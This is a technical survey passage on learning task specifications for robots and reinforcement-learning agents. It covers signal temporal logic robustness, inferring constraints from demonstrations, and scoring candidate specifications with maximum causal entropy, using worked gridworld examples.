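Signal temporal logic (STL) is designed for measurements such as distance and speed. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators can have time limits, such as "within the first 20 seconds". Each formula also has a robustness score, which *TGPO* (2025) credits to Donzé and Maler (2010). The score measures how comfortably a trace satisfies the formula, or how badly it violates it. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives the usual rules:

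- An inequality such as d ≥ 2 scores d − 2.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller score, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from lava, and its distances at four moments are 4.1, 2.9, 2.3 and 3.5 metres. The margins are 2.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 1.5, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.3. If the closest approach had been 1.6 metres, the robustness would have been −0.4. If the robot must also come within 0.5 metres of a charger, and gets as close as 0.1 metres, the robustness of this second rule is 0.4. The robustness of the two rules together is the smaller value, 0.3.

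A positive score means the trace satisfies the formula. A score of 0.3 for the lava rule also means measurement errors of less than 0.3 metres cannot change the verdict, which a plain yes or no would not show.

The size of the score depends on the units, however. Suppose the battery must stay above 20% and falls to 35%, a margin of 15. If the designer measures distance in metres, the lava margin is 0.3, which is the smaller of the two and so sets the combined robustness. In centimetres, the lava margin is 30, so the robustness is 15. To raise the score, the robot would have to keep further from the lava if distance is in metres, but use less battery if it is in centimetres. The units never affect whether a trace succeeds, but they affect which successful trace ranks highest, so the problem of relative scales partly returns. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal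 Logic* (2025) also points out that there are several competing definitions of the score.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn against maximising average robustness. A policy can earn a high average from a few excellent runs while breaking the rule in most of the others:

| Policy | Closest approach to lava | Average robustness | Runs that keep the rule |
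|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.3 metres in every run | 0.30 | 100% |
| Erratic | 5 metres in 20% of runs, 1.9 metres in the rest | 0.52 | 20% |

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. They also avoid using robustness as a reward at each step, because it depends on the largest and smallest values over the whole run. Instead they convert the formula into a reward machine with clocks. In simulations, their policies satisfied the formulas more often than policies trained on robustness, and even had higher robustness scores. (Their printed rule for "and" takes the larger score, which is a slip.)

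### Constraints added to a known reward

Sometimes the designer knows what the robot should achieve but not what it has to avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the known reward, such as −1 for every step until the robot reaches the charger, and infer the constraints from demonstrations. A constraint can forbid a state, an action or a feature such as "red".

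They assume that the demonstrator chooses each permitted trace ξ with probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R is the total reward. If a constraint forbids traces that previously had a combined probability of m, each remaining trace becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. The best constraint is therefore the one with the largest m that does not forbid any demonstration:

C* = argmax over C of Pr(traces that C forbids), where C forbids no demonstration

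Suppose there are three routes to a charger, and the robot loses 1 for every step:

| Route | No constraints | Red forbidden | Blue forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through lava, 3 steps | 66.5% | 0% | 88.1% |
| Through water, 4 steps | 24.5% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Plain tiles, 5 steps | 9.0% | 26.9% | 11.9% |

If the demonstrator always takes the plain route, the learner first forbids red, which removes 66.5% of the probability. It then forbids blue, which removes 73.1% of what is left. The second constraint is wrong because the true task allows water as long as the robot dries off before recharging. A demonstration through water would prevent this mistake, but the learner still could not find the drying rule, because each of its constraints applies to a single step. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their method of tracking features over time might extend to constraints that depend on history.

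The learner adds constraints one at a time because finding the best combination is NP-hard. After two rounds, its constraints remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would. This bound falls as the number of constraints grows, but never below 63%. The learner stops when another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. The designer also has to restrict the candidate constraints, because otherwise the best choice is always to forbid every state-action pair that the demonstrator did not use.

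Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 board with 100 demonstrations. It correctly identified a forbidden feature, action and state, but missed a forbidden diagonal move that an agent would rarely make. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method first inferred a reward from people crossing the empty floor. It then correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some blocked squares and marked three free ones as blocked.

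This approach removes the need to find the right lava penalty, because it forbids the tile outright instead of penalizing it. It also keeps the preference for short routes, which a specification alone lacks. A constraint on "red" still applies if the board changes, but a constraint on one particular tile may not.

But the designer needs to know the reward or learn it separately, and every demonstration has to obey the constraints. If wind even once blows the demonstrator onto lava, the learner cannot forbid red. Even without such accidents, the probability formula is exact only for deterministic dynamics.

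### What a yes-or-no condition leaves out

A specification cannot rank successful traces by speed or resource use. A designer can set a limit, such as "use at most 12 units of energy", but a robot that uses 12 units satisfies it just as well as one that uses 3.

In the race example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the runner hurries because each step carries a risk of losing. If that risk is p, a runner who needs n steps wins with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 5%, that is about 60% for 10 steps and 46% for 15.

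The risk acts like a discount factor of 1 − p, so if the finishing time is uncertain, the runner does not necessarily minimise the average time. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 2 or 20 steps with equal probability, for an average of 11:

| Risk of losing per step | Steady route wins | Uncertain route wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 46.6% |

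With the higher risk, the runner chooses the route that is slower on average.

The risk of losing at each step also determines how much danger the runner accepts for speed. Suppose sprinting takes 10 steps with a 5% chance of a fall that loses the race, and jogging takes 15 steps with no chance of a fall. The runner should sprint only if the risk of losing from other causes is above about 1% per step. A designer could choose this trade-off directly with a reward, but with "win the race" it depends on the environment.

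A runner whose only rival always finishes at step 20 faces no such risk, and can arrive at step 5 or step 19 with the same result. To restore the incentive to arrive early, the designer can add an artificial risk at each step, which amounts to discounting, or combine several deadlines. For example, a planner could award one point for each of the rules "arrive by step 1", "arrive by step 2" and so on up to step 20. Arriving at step n then earns 21 − n points, so these yes-or-no rules add up to a numerical reward that falls by one point with each step of delay.

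### Sparse feedback

A specification also gives little guidance to an agent that learns by trial and error. Suppose a task requires 8 particular moves in a row, with four actions to choose from each time. An agent acting at random succeeds once in 4⁸ = 65,536 episodes on average, and if the task requires 12 moves, about once in 17 million. Until the first success, every episode scores 0, however close the agent came to the goal. A planner that knows the dynamics avoids this problem because it can calculate the probability of success without running any episodes.

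*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with values between 0 and 1. In a task where a cart must balance a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. At 0.05 radians it is about 0.76. "And" and "always" take the smallest value, and "or" and "eventually" take the largest, much as in STL. A monitor stores the largest and smallest values so far and gives a reward at every step. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the reward is zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode.

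They compared these graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 standard test environments. Average task completion was higher with graded monitors than with yes-or-no monitors in 11 of them. The hand-written rewards did best in 9, including a task where a jointed arm has to swing upwards:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
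| Acrobot (swinging arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

For the cart, and perhaps for other tasks, the completion measure is an average of the same graded values that the monitor rewards, which may favour the graded monitor. The benefit was smaller on simple grids, where straight-line measures of progress ignore walls and can lead the agent into a dead end.

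Graded rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot with 20 steps left is next to a charger, where "at a charger" has a value of 0.9. If it stays where it is, it earns 20 × 0.9 = 18. If it tries to move onto the charger, it has an 80% chance of earning 20 and a 20% chance of slipping into lava and earning nothing, for an average of 16. A robot that maximises this reward therefore never recharges, whereas under the original specification it should move.

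Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) build the potentials from two learned value functions for each proposition, which estimate how close the agent is to making it true and to making it false. The agent combines these by taking the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or", so with five propositions it needs only 10 value functions for 2³² (about 4.3 billion) logically different formulas.

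These estimates can be misleading. An agent near a red circle and a green triangle seems close to a red triangle, even if no red triangle is nearby. However, a bad potential at worst slows learning. In a simulation of a robot arm with boxes and drawers, the agent scored zero on all three tasks without the shaping. With it, the agent learned to hold up a red box and earned an average of 0.61 out of 1 for finding and lifting a green one.

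*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) instead uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed episode as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. It combines this with the imagined experiences that reward machines make possible. In simulated parking tasks, the combination was always the best method or close to it, while a standard learning algorithm failed on the harder tasks.

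### Where the propositions come from

All of these languages require a way to tell whether the robot is on lava or wet. In a simulated gridworld, a program can look up the colour of the tile, but a real robot needs a detector, whose small errors add up over a trace. If a lava detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, about 18% of 20-step traces will contain at least one and seem to break the lava rule, even if the robot never went near lava.

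The vocabulary also limits what the learner can discover. Without a proposition for water, the learner can express the drying rule only by listing individual tiles, which would be useless on another board. IRL has a similar problem when the designer supplies its features. A neural network can learn a reward from raw observations, but that reward doesn't provide propositions that people can read or combine.

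Olivieri and colleagues let the designer write propositions as formulas about the robot's measurements. In one example, a warehouse robot must be within a distance r of an object with a particular identification number and a weight below 10. A general-purpose solver checks the formula at every step, so nobody has to program a separate detector. A program replaces each formula with a letter and converts the result into an ordinary automaton.

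To stay manageable, the logic leaves out operators that compare a measurement with its value at the next step. A rule against accelerating too sharply would therefore need acceleration, or the previous speed, among the measurements. The method works well if the robot already knows its position and the weight of its load, but cannot find "wet" in a camera image. Any coordinates in the formula also tie it to one layout. If the formula defines an unsafe area as x between 3 and 5, someone has to change these numbers when the area moves.

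The first neural reward machines learned symbols from images but needed a known automaton, while the later version by Dewidar and Umili learned the automaton too. In both, a neural network assigns a probability to each symbol, and the machine moves to a mixture of states weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the network considers a tile 70% likely to be water and 30% likely to be plain, a machine in the "dry" state becomes 70% "wet" and 30% "dry". The machine then predicts the reward, and training uses the prediction error to adjust the network and, in the later version, the automaton.

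Performance was similar with images and map coordinates, and with 5 or 30 machine states. But the method learns its symbols only from the reward, so it isn't trained to distinguish two kinds of tile that affect the reward in the same way. If they affect the reward differently in a later task, the learned vocabulary may be inadequate.

Li and colleagues train detectors on recorded behaviour in which each step is labelled with the propositions that are true. The agent can then carry out any reward machine that uses these propositions, without seeing the true rewards. It learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no recording involved more than one box. They also trained a model to predict the rewards for complete tasks directly. In the robot simulation, an agent trained with this model earned high predicted rewards but almost no reward under the true labels. The recordings contained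 few or no successes at some of these tasks, so the model had little to learn from, while the detectors needed only examples of each proposition.

In these experiments, a hand-written program supplied the labels. Li and colleagues suggest that people could supply them instead, but they would first have to agree on what each proposition means. One person might label a robot "wet" after a splash, and another only after it has stood in water. The same formula for the drying rule would then accept different traces depending on who labeled them.

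## Scoring a candidate specification against the demonstrations

Once the designer has chosen a language and a list of propositions, the learner can generate many candidate specifications and needs a way to rank them. Counting how many demonstrations satisfy each one would give a top score to "anything goes", the set of all traces, because every demonstration satisfies it. Requiring a perfect fit would rule out the true task if the wind blew the demonstrator onto lava even once.

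A better score also accounts for how easily an agent could satisfy the candidate by accident. A robot that wanders at random will often miss a particular brown tile, so a demonstration that misses it is weak evidence for a rule against brown. The same robot will rarely reach a charger without touching lava, so a demonstration that does this is much stronger evidence for a rule that requires it.

### Violation cost

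Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, proposed a score of this kind for LTL formulas. It starts from the violation cost of a trace, which is the smallest number of steps that someone would have to delete for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula. Later steps count for less:

Viol(ξ) = min over D of Σ γᵗ for t in D, where ξ without the steps in D satisfies φ

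With a discount factor of 0.9, a trace that touches lava at steps 3 and 7 has a cost of 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ ≈ 1.21 under "never touch lava". A yes-or-no check would not distinguish this trace from one spent entirely on lava.

The learner subtracts the expected cost of an agent that acts at random from the cost of the demonstrations. The lower the result, the better the formula explains them. "Anything goes" scores 0 because nobody can violate it. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe the comparison as one between an optimal agent and a random one, but Kasenberg and Scheutz use the demonstrator's own behaviour.)

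The cost can be based on what happened or on what the demonstrator tried to do. Kasenberg and Scheutz show the difference with a world that has a good state, a bad state and two actions. "Try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and "don't try" always leads to the bad one. The task is to be in the good state at every step. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, the demonstrator always tried, but only one demonstration reached the good state.

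When the score used only the states, the true formula tied with "always false", which nothing can satisfy, and the search returned the true formula in 2 of 20 runs. In the version that uses the actions, the learner builds a policy that repeats the demonstrator's choices in the situations the demonstrations cover and acts at random elsewhere, then calculates that policy's expected violation cost. With this version, the search returned the true formula in all 20 runs.

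Kasenberg and Scheutz also count the symbols in each formula and keep every formula that no other beats on both simplicity and fit. The designer has to choose among them. In the example above, some runs also returned "always in the good state now or at the next step", which fitted better than the true formula (−0.94 against −0.46) but needed five symbols instead of two. Choosing by fit alone in those runs would have selected the wrong formula.

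The method was slow. The version that uses actions took about nine hours on average with a simulated vacuum cleaner in a world of 77 states. It never returned the formula that generated the demonstrations, although it found simpler ones that led to the same behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward on states could express both their test tasks and that IRL would probably find it faster. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia add that a difference in violation costs is not a probability, so a learner cannot combine it with a prior.

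### Deriving a score from a demonstrator model

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues start from the probability that someone attempting φ would produce a given trace. Suppose the demonstrator satisfies φ in a fraction p of attempts. Many ways of behaving have this success rate, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that is otherwise as random as possible:

Pr(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp(λ·φ(ξ)) / Z

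Here w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities δ(s, a, s′) along the trace, λ controls how strongly the demonstrator favours success, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Since φ(ξ) is either 0 or 1, the exponential is e^λ for every acceptable trace and 1 for every other trace. Let W be the total weight w of the acceptable traces and W′ the total weight of the rest. The acceptable traces must have a combined probability of p, so:

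e^λ·W / Z = p and W′ / Z = 1 − p

An acceptable trace therefore has probability w(ξ)·p/W, and an unacceptable one has probability w(ξ)·(1 − p)/W′.

An agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random produces ξ with probability w(ξ)/(W + W′). It satisfies φ with probability q = W/(W + W′), which is the random satisfaction rate. Substituting these gives:

- If ξ satisfies φ: Pr(ξ | φ) = Pr(ξ | random) · p/q
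- If ξ violates φ: Pr(ξ | φ) = Pr(ξ | random) · (1 − p)/(1 − q)

For example, if the demonstrator succeeds 80% of the time and a random agent 1% of the time, every successful trace is 80 times as probable as it would be under random actions, and every failed trace is about a fifth as probable.

For m demonstrations, of which N satisfy φ, the learner multiplies these probabilities and takes the logarithm. The factor Pr(ξ | random) is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the comparison:

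Score = N·ln(p/q) + (m − N)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The learner doesn't know p, but it can estimate it as N/m. The score then becomes:

Score = m · KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart, including when p falls below q. If no demonstration touches lava, "touch lava at some point" would get the same score as "never touch lava", because the demonstrations violate the first as consistently as they satisfy the second. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore require the demonstrator to do at least as well as random actions, so they reject any candidate for which p is less than q.

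The learner only has to calculate q from the dynamics. Calculating q exactly is a hard counting problem in general. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first roughly estimated it by simulating random behaviour, then found the exact value with a decision diagram, which took 0.4 seconds on average for their gridworld.

### A worked example with five demonstrations

Here is how several candidates would score with five demonstrations:

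| Candidate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random satisfaction rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A weak rule | 5 | 0.5 | 3.47 |
| A looser rule | 5 | 0.05 | 14.98 |
| A stricter rule | 4 | 0.01 | 15.93 |
| A very strict rule | 2 | 0.001 | 10.45 |

The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the demonstrations are under the candidate than under random actions. For the looser rule, each demonstration is 1/0.05 = 20 times as probable, so all five together are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as probable, and ln(3.2 million) is 14.98. The score of the stricter rule is:

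5 × [0.8·ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.99)] = 5 × (3.506 − 0.320) = 15.93

The stricter rule scores 0.95 higher, meaning the demonstrations are about 2.6 times as probable under it, even though one of them breaks it. The learner treats that one as a failed attempt. This tolerance is useful when demonstrators sometimes fail by accident, but if the looser rule was the real task, the learner has misclassified a correct demonstration.

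Small errors in q can reverse such a close result. A simulation of 1,000 random runs would contain about 10 that satisfy the stricter rule, give or take 3. If it produced 13, the stricter rule's score would fall by 1.05 and the looser rule would score higher.

The result also depends on how reliable the demonstrator is. In his dissertation, Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests estimating the success rate when there are many demonstrations and setting it by hand when there are few. Using the same rate for both rules gives:

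| Success rate | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated separately for each rule | 14.98 | 15.93 |
| Set to 90% | 14.45 | 15.71 |
| Set to 99% | 14.93 | 13.79 |

The looser rule scores higher if the designer sets the demonstrator's success rate above about 97%, because one failure in five demonstrations is then too improbable under the stricter rule.

### Why strict rules tend to win

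Suppose every trace that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one. If the looser rule is the real task and the demonstrator chooses among successful traces at random, each successful trace also satisfies the stricter rule with probability 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The chance that at least four out of five satisfy it is about 0.7%, which seems to justify the stricter rule.

But a learner compares many candidates. The gridworld experiment of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had 930. If all of them were this strict, about six would pass the same test by chance.

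People also have habits that are not part of the task. A demonstrator who prefers short routes will always reach the charger quickly, so "reach a charger within 6 steps" fits the demonstrations as well as "reach a charger" and has a lower random satisfaction rate. The specification with the deadline would wrongly score higher because, under the model, the demonstrator has no preference among successful traces. More demonstrations by the same person would increase the difference in score.

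The worst case is the specification that contains only the demonstrated traces. On a board without wind, with four actions and ten steps, a random agent produces one of five given traces with probability 5/4¹⁰, or about 0.000005. This specification therefore scores 61.27, far higher than any rule in the example, even though it is useless on a new board.

Vazquez-Chanlatte acknowledges that the likelihood alone leads to overfitting and uses a prior that favours short descriptions. Suppose each additional bit of description halves a candidate's prior probability, which subtracts ln 2 = 0.69 from its score. Listing five sequences of ten moves takes 100 bits, at two bits per move, so the score falls from 61.27 to −8.0. A looser rule that takes 20 bits falls from 14.98 to 1.1 and so scores higher than the list. The stricter rule also scores below the looser one if its description is even two bits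 longer. The prior therefore often decides close cases, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call good priors essential to avoid overfitting.

A moderate preference for strict rules is still reasonable. When the dynamics are deterministic, q is proportional to the number of acceptable traces, so the smallest set that explains the demonstrations scores highest. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that this is the "size principle" from research on how people learn concepts. If someone gives 2, 8, 16 and 64 as examples of a set of numbers, "powers of two" is a better guess than "even numbers" because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

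### When chance affects the outcome

When the outcome depends partly on chance, the formula for Pr(ξ | φ) is flawed because it makes every successful trace more probable, including those that succeed only because the wind was favourable. It works as if the demonstrator could influence the wind.

Suppose a robot has one move left. Going north reaches a charger with probability 0.5 and going east with probability 0.1, and otherwise the wind blows the robot onto lava. A random agent succeeds 30% of the time. If the demonstrator succeeds 40% of the time, it must be going north in 75% of attempts, since 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. The maximum entropy formula gives a different explanation for the same success rate:

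| | Actual value | Maximum entropy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator goes north | 75% | 55% |
| North reaches the charger | 50% | 61% |
| East reaches the charger | 10% | 15% |

The formula predicts a demonstrator who is less competent but luckier. It would allow a success rate of 90%, although no policy can exceed 50% here. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain that the formula is correct only if the dynamics are deterministic or the demonstrator commits to a sequence of actions without watching what happens. Otherwise it is too optimistic, and in their opening example it would not predict that a robot corrects its course after slipping.

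### Maximum causal entropy

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia fix this with the principle of maximum causal entropy, in which each action may depend only on what has happened so far. The model makes the demonstrator's actions as random as possible for a given success rate but leaves the wind's probabilities unchanged. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL.

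The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode, using what is called a soft Bellman recursion:

- After the last step, V = θ if the trace satisfies φ, and V = 0 if it doesn't.
- For each action a, Q(a) is the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
- Before each action, V = ln Σ exp(Q(a)), summed over the available actions.

The demonstrator then chooses action a with probability exp(Q(a) − V). The logarithm of the sum is a soft maximum, like the one Todorov used to combine rewards. If it were an ordinary maximum, the recursion would calculate the best possible policy. (At one point the text of the paper swaps the average and the soft maximum, but its equations are correct.)

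The number θ is the rationality coefficient. In the example with one move left, Q is 0.5θ for north and 0.1θ for east, which gives:

| θ | Demonstrator goes north | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 2.75 | 75% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 45% |
| 10 | 98% | 49% |

The success rate always rises with θ, so a program can find the right value by bisection, which halves the range of possible values at each attempt. Narrowing a range from 16 to less than 0.001 takes 14 attempts.

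Because θ is tuned, the score also doesn't depend on which numbers are assigned to success and failure, as long as they differ. If success were worth 100 instead of 1, the tuned θ would be one hundredth as large and the predicted behaviour would be the same.

### Learning from a failed demonstration

The two models treat failures very differently. In the maximum entropy formula, every failed trace is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable as under random actions, whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. This is always less than 1 if the demonstrator succeeds more often than a random agent, so any failure counts against the true task. The causal model also considers which action the demonstrator chose. With one move left and a success rate of 40%, the probabilities compared with random actions are:

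| Failed attempt | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Goes north and is blown onto lava | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Goes east and is blown onto lava | 0.86 | 0.5 |

Going north is evidence that the robot wanted to reach the charger, even though the wind prevented it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested this on the failed demonstration that opens their paper, a 15-step episode in which the robot slips with probability 1/32. They set the success rate to 0.9 by hand because estimating it from a single failure would give zero, which is below the random rate and would exclude the true task.

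The causal model made this demonstration more than three times as probable under the full task as under "avoid lava", "recharge" or "anything goes". With the maximum entropy model, the logarithms compared with "anything goes" were −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the full task. The true task therefore came last, and "anything goes" came first. (These values match the formula if the logarithms are to base 2 and the trace violates all three candidates. The random satisfaction rates would then be about 0.29, 0.11 and 0.10.)

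Unlike violation cost, the causal score still doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation describes how to add this distinction by assuming that the agent sometimes fails to notice a violation. For example, if the agent overlooks each lava tile with probability 0.1, a trace that touches one tile counts as a success with probability 0.1, and a trace that touches two with probability 0.01. A short slip onto lava is then no longer a complete failure, and the modelled agent has a reason to leave the lava quickly, which it doesn't have under the original 0/1 reward.

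### Compressing the histories

The recursion requires a value for every history, and there are over a billion histories of ten steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia make this manageable by treating the histories as a tree and simplifying it in two ways:

- If a choice makes no difference to the result, they remove it. Once the robot has touched lava, for example, nothing it does can satisfy "never touch lava", so the rest of that branch becomes a single 0.
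- If two branches are identical, they keep only one copy. Two histories that have led to the same tile at the same step, with the robot wet in both, have the same possible futures under the drying rule.

The program must add ln 4, or about 1.39, for every action it skips, because the soft maximum of four equal values V is V + ln 4. It doesn't need to correct for skipped chance events, because the average of equal values is the same value.

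The method converts every choice and chance event into yes-or-no questions so that it can use existing software. At each step, two bits represent the four actions and five coin flips represent the wind, because all five come up heads with probability 1/32. A specification for ten steps becomes a function with 70 yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no result. The simplified tree becomes a binary decision diagram, a data structure that engineers use to check circuits and programs.

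The demonstrations record only actions and states, so a solver has to find coin flips that would explain each move. Programs can also combine the diagrams for two rules directly, for example into one for "avoid lava and recharge", without building the full tree.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the diagram grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, if the rest of the problem stays the same. For an 8-by-8 board, ten steps and a monitor with five internal states, their upper limit is about 2.9 million nodes. In practice the diagrams are far smaller, and the one for the full gridworld task had 577 nodes.

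A designer who knew the monitor could avoid the tree by running the recursion on combinations of tile, monitor state and time step. With five monitor states and four actions, that would take 12,800 entries. The decision diagram is even smaller because it skips choices that don't matter, and nobody has to work out separately what needs to be remembered.

### Six demonstrations, one of them a failure

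The main experiment used an 8-by-8 gridworld in which the robot slipped to the left with probability 1/32. The task was to recharge within ten steps while obeying the lava and drying rules. The six demonstrations were not labeled as successes or failures. Five satisfied the task, but in the sixth the robot kept slipping left and could not dry off in time.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared "anything goes" with every combination of the three rules. They set the success rate for each candidate to the share of demonstrations that satisfied it:

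| Candidate | Log likelihood relative to "anything goes" | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |
| Recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 | 850 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 | 523 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 | 1,842 |
| All three rules | 27 | 577 |

The full task had the highest score despite the failed demonstration. Its score was 12 higher than that of the version without the lava rule, so the demonstrations were about 163,000 times as probable under it. Building each diagram took at most two seconds.

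"Avoid lava" alone scored −22, which means random actions would have been far more likely to produce these demonstrations than an attempt to avoid lava. This is probably because an agent trying only to avoid lava would stay well away from it, whereas the demonstrators had to get to a charger. The maximum entropy score could not show that random actions were the better explanation, because it is never negative for a candidate that the demonstrator satisfies at least as often as a random agent.

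A rule's value also depends on which other rules are present. Adding the lava rule to "recharge" alone lowers the score from 5 to 4, but adding it to "recharge" and the drying rule raises the score from 15 to 27. A learner that judged each rule separately would reject both the lava and drying rules.

This experiment is a fairly easy test of the score because every candidate consists of rules from the true task. No candidate is a stricter rule that happens to fit the demonstrations, the kind most likely to cause overfitting. In 2018, a NeurIPS reviewer of the earlier method encouraged Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues to try more complex problems, but the causal method's experiments also used small gridworlds.

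Chance events reduce overfitting somewhat. If wind interferes with probability 1/32 at each step, even a perfect agent can follow one exact ten-step route only about 73% of the time. If the designer sets the success rate to 90%, no agent can achieve it under a specification that accepts only that trace. As Vazquez-Chanlatte puts it, the learner has to balance removing traces from the specification, which makes the demonstrated actions look like the only good choices, against adding traces, which makes those actions look less risky. But a specification with many memorised traces could still score well, so the learner needs a prior.

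### What IRL does with the same demonstrations

Maximum causal entropy IRL uses the same recursion, but adds a reward at every step instead of only at the end, and fits a set of feature weights instead of the single number θ:

| | IRL | Specification inference |
|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | A list of features | A set of candidate specifications |
| The learner finds | A weight for each feature | The best candidate and one value of θ for it |
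| The model has to match | The average value of each feature | The success rate |
| How the learner improves its answer | Adjusts all the weights gradually | Tries another candidate |

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia report no IRL results for the six demonstrations, although both methods assign probabilities to the same traces and could be compared directly.

If the features include being wet, IRL could account for a detour to a brown tile by giving that feature a negative weight. But the robot would then minimise the time it spends wet, which is a different task from following the drying rule. Suppose the episode ends at the charger, and a wet robot is two steps from a charger and six steps from a brown tile. If each wet step carries a penalty of w, going straight to the charger gives a total penalty of 2w and drying off first gives at least 6w, so the robot recharges while wet however large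 w is. If the brown tile were one step away and on the route to the charger, the same reward would make the robot dry off first. Demonstrations of this second kind alone would not rule out the reward.

IRL doesn't need a list of complete tasks, and it can learn preferences that a specification leaves out, such as how far the demonstrator will walk to avoid getting wet. It is also easier to optimise, because the mismatch in each feature indicates whether to raise or lower that feature's weight, while the specification score gives no such direction for improving a candidate. Scoring takes one to two seconds per diagram, so scoring all 930 candidates from the maximum entropy experiment one by one would take roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Doing the same for the trillion possible tables of a four-state monitor would take tens of thousands of years.

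## Searching for the best specification

A learner cannot improve a specification in small steps the way IRL adjusts feature weights, because there is nothing halfway between "visit brown before yellow" and "visit blue before yellow". Changing one symbol in a formula, or one entry in an automaton's table, can change whether thousands of traces satisfy the specification.

According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2021), most earlier methods either went through formulas one by one or changed a formula at random and kept the changes that helped. The Berkeley group has since developed three alternatives. One skips formulas that cannot be the best, another uses the demonstrations to decide what to try next, and the third queries a language model about the task.

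### Ordering candidates by implication

The 2017 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2018, reduces the number of candidates that need a full score. Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a rule is quick, but calculating the random satisfaction rate is slow, so the aim is to calculate it as rarely as possible.

Suppose four demonstrations reach a charger after 6 steps and a fifth after 8 steps, and the candidates are deadlines:

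| Reach a charger within | Demonstrations that fit | Random satisfaction rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 5 | 0.30 | 6.02 |
| 12 steps | 5 | 0.15 | 9.49 |
| 8 steps | 5 | 0.08 | 12.63 |
| 7 steps | 4 | 0.06 | 8.81 |
| 6 steps | 4 | 0.04 | 10.41 |

These rules are nested, since every trace that meets a shorter deadline also meets the longer ones. Among nested rules that fit the same demonstrations, the strictest always has the highest score, because random actions satisfy it least often while the demonstrator's success rate stays the same. The learner needs full scores only for 8 steps and 6 steps. (The paper prints the inequality behind this argument, Lemma 2, the wrong way round, but the proof has the right direction.)

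With five demonstrations, the rules in a nested list fall into at most six groups, based on how many demonstrations fit each rule, from zero to five. A binary search finds the strictest rule in each group. For a list of 1,000 rules, each search takes about ten quick checks, and the learner then makes at most six slow calculations.

Most rules are not nested. For example, "visit a brown tile" and "visit a blue tile" each accept traces that the other rejects. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore arrange the candidates in a graph, with an arrow from each rule to the slightly looser rules that it implies. The search starts from "false", which accepts nothing, and moves towards "anything goes". At each candidate, the learner counts the demonstrations that fit. If one of the stricter rules directly before it in the graph fits just as many, the learner skips the slow calculation, because the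 stricter rule must score at least as high.

### The 2018 experiment

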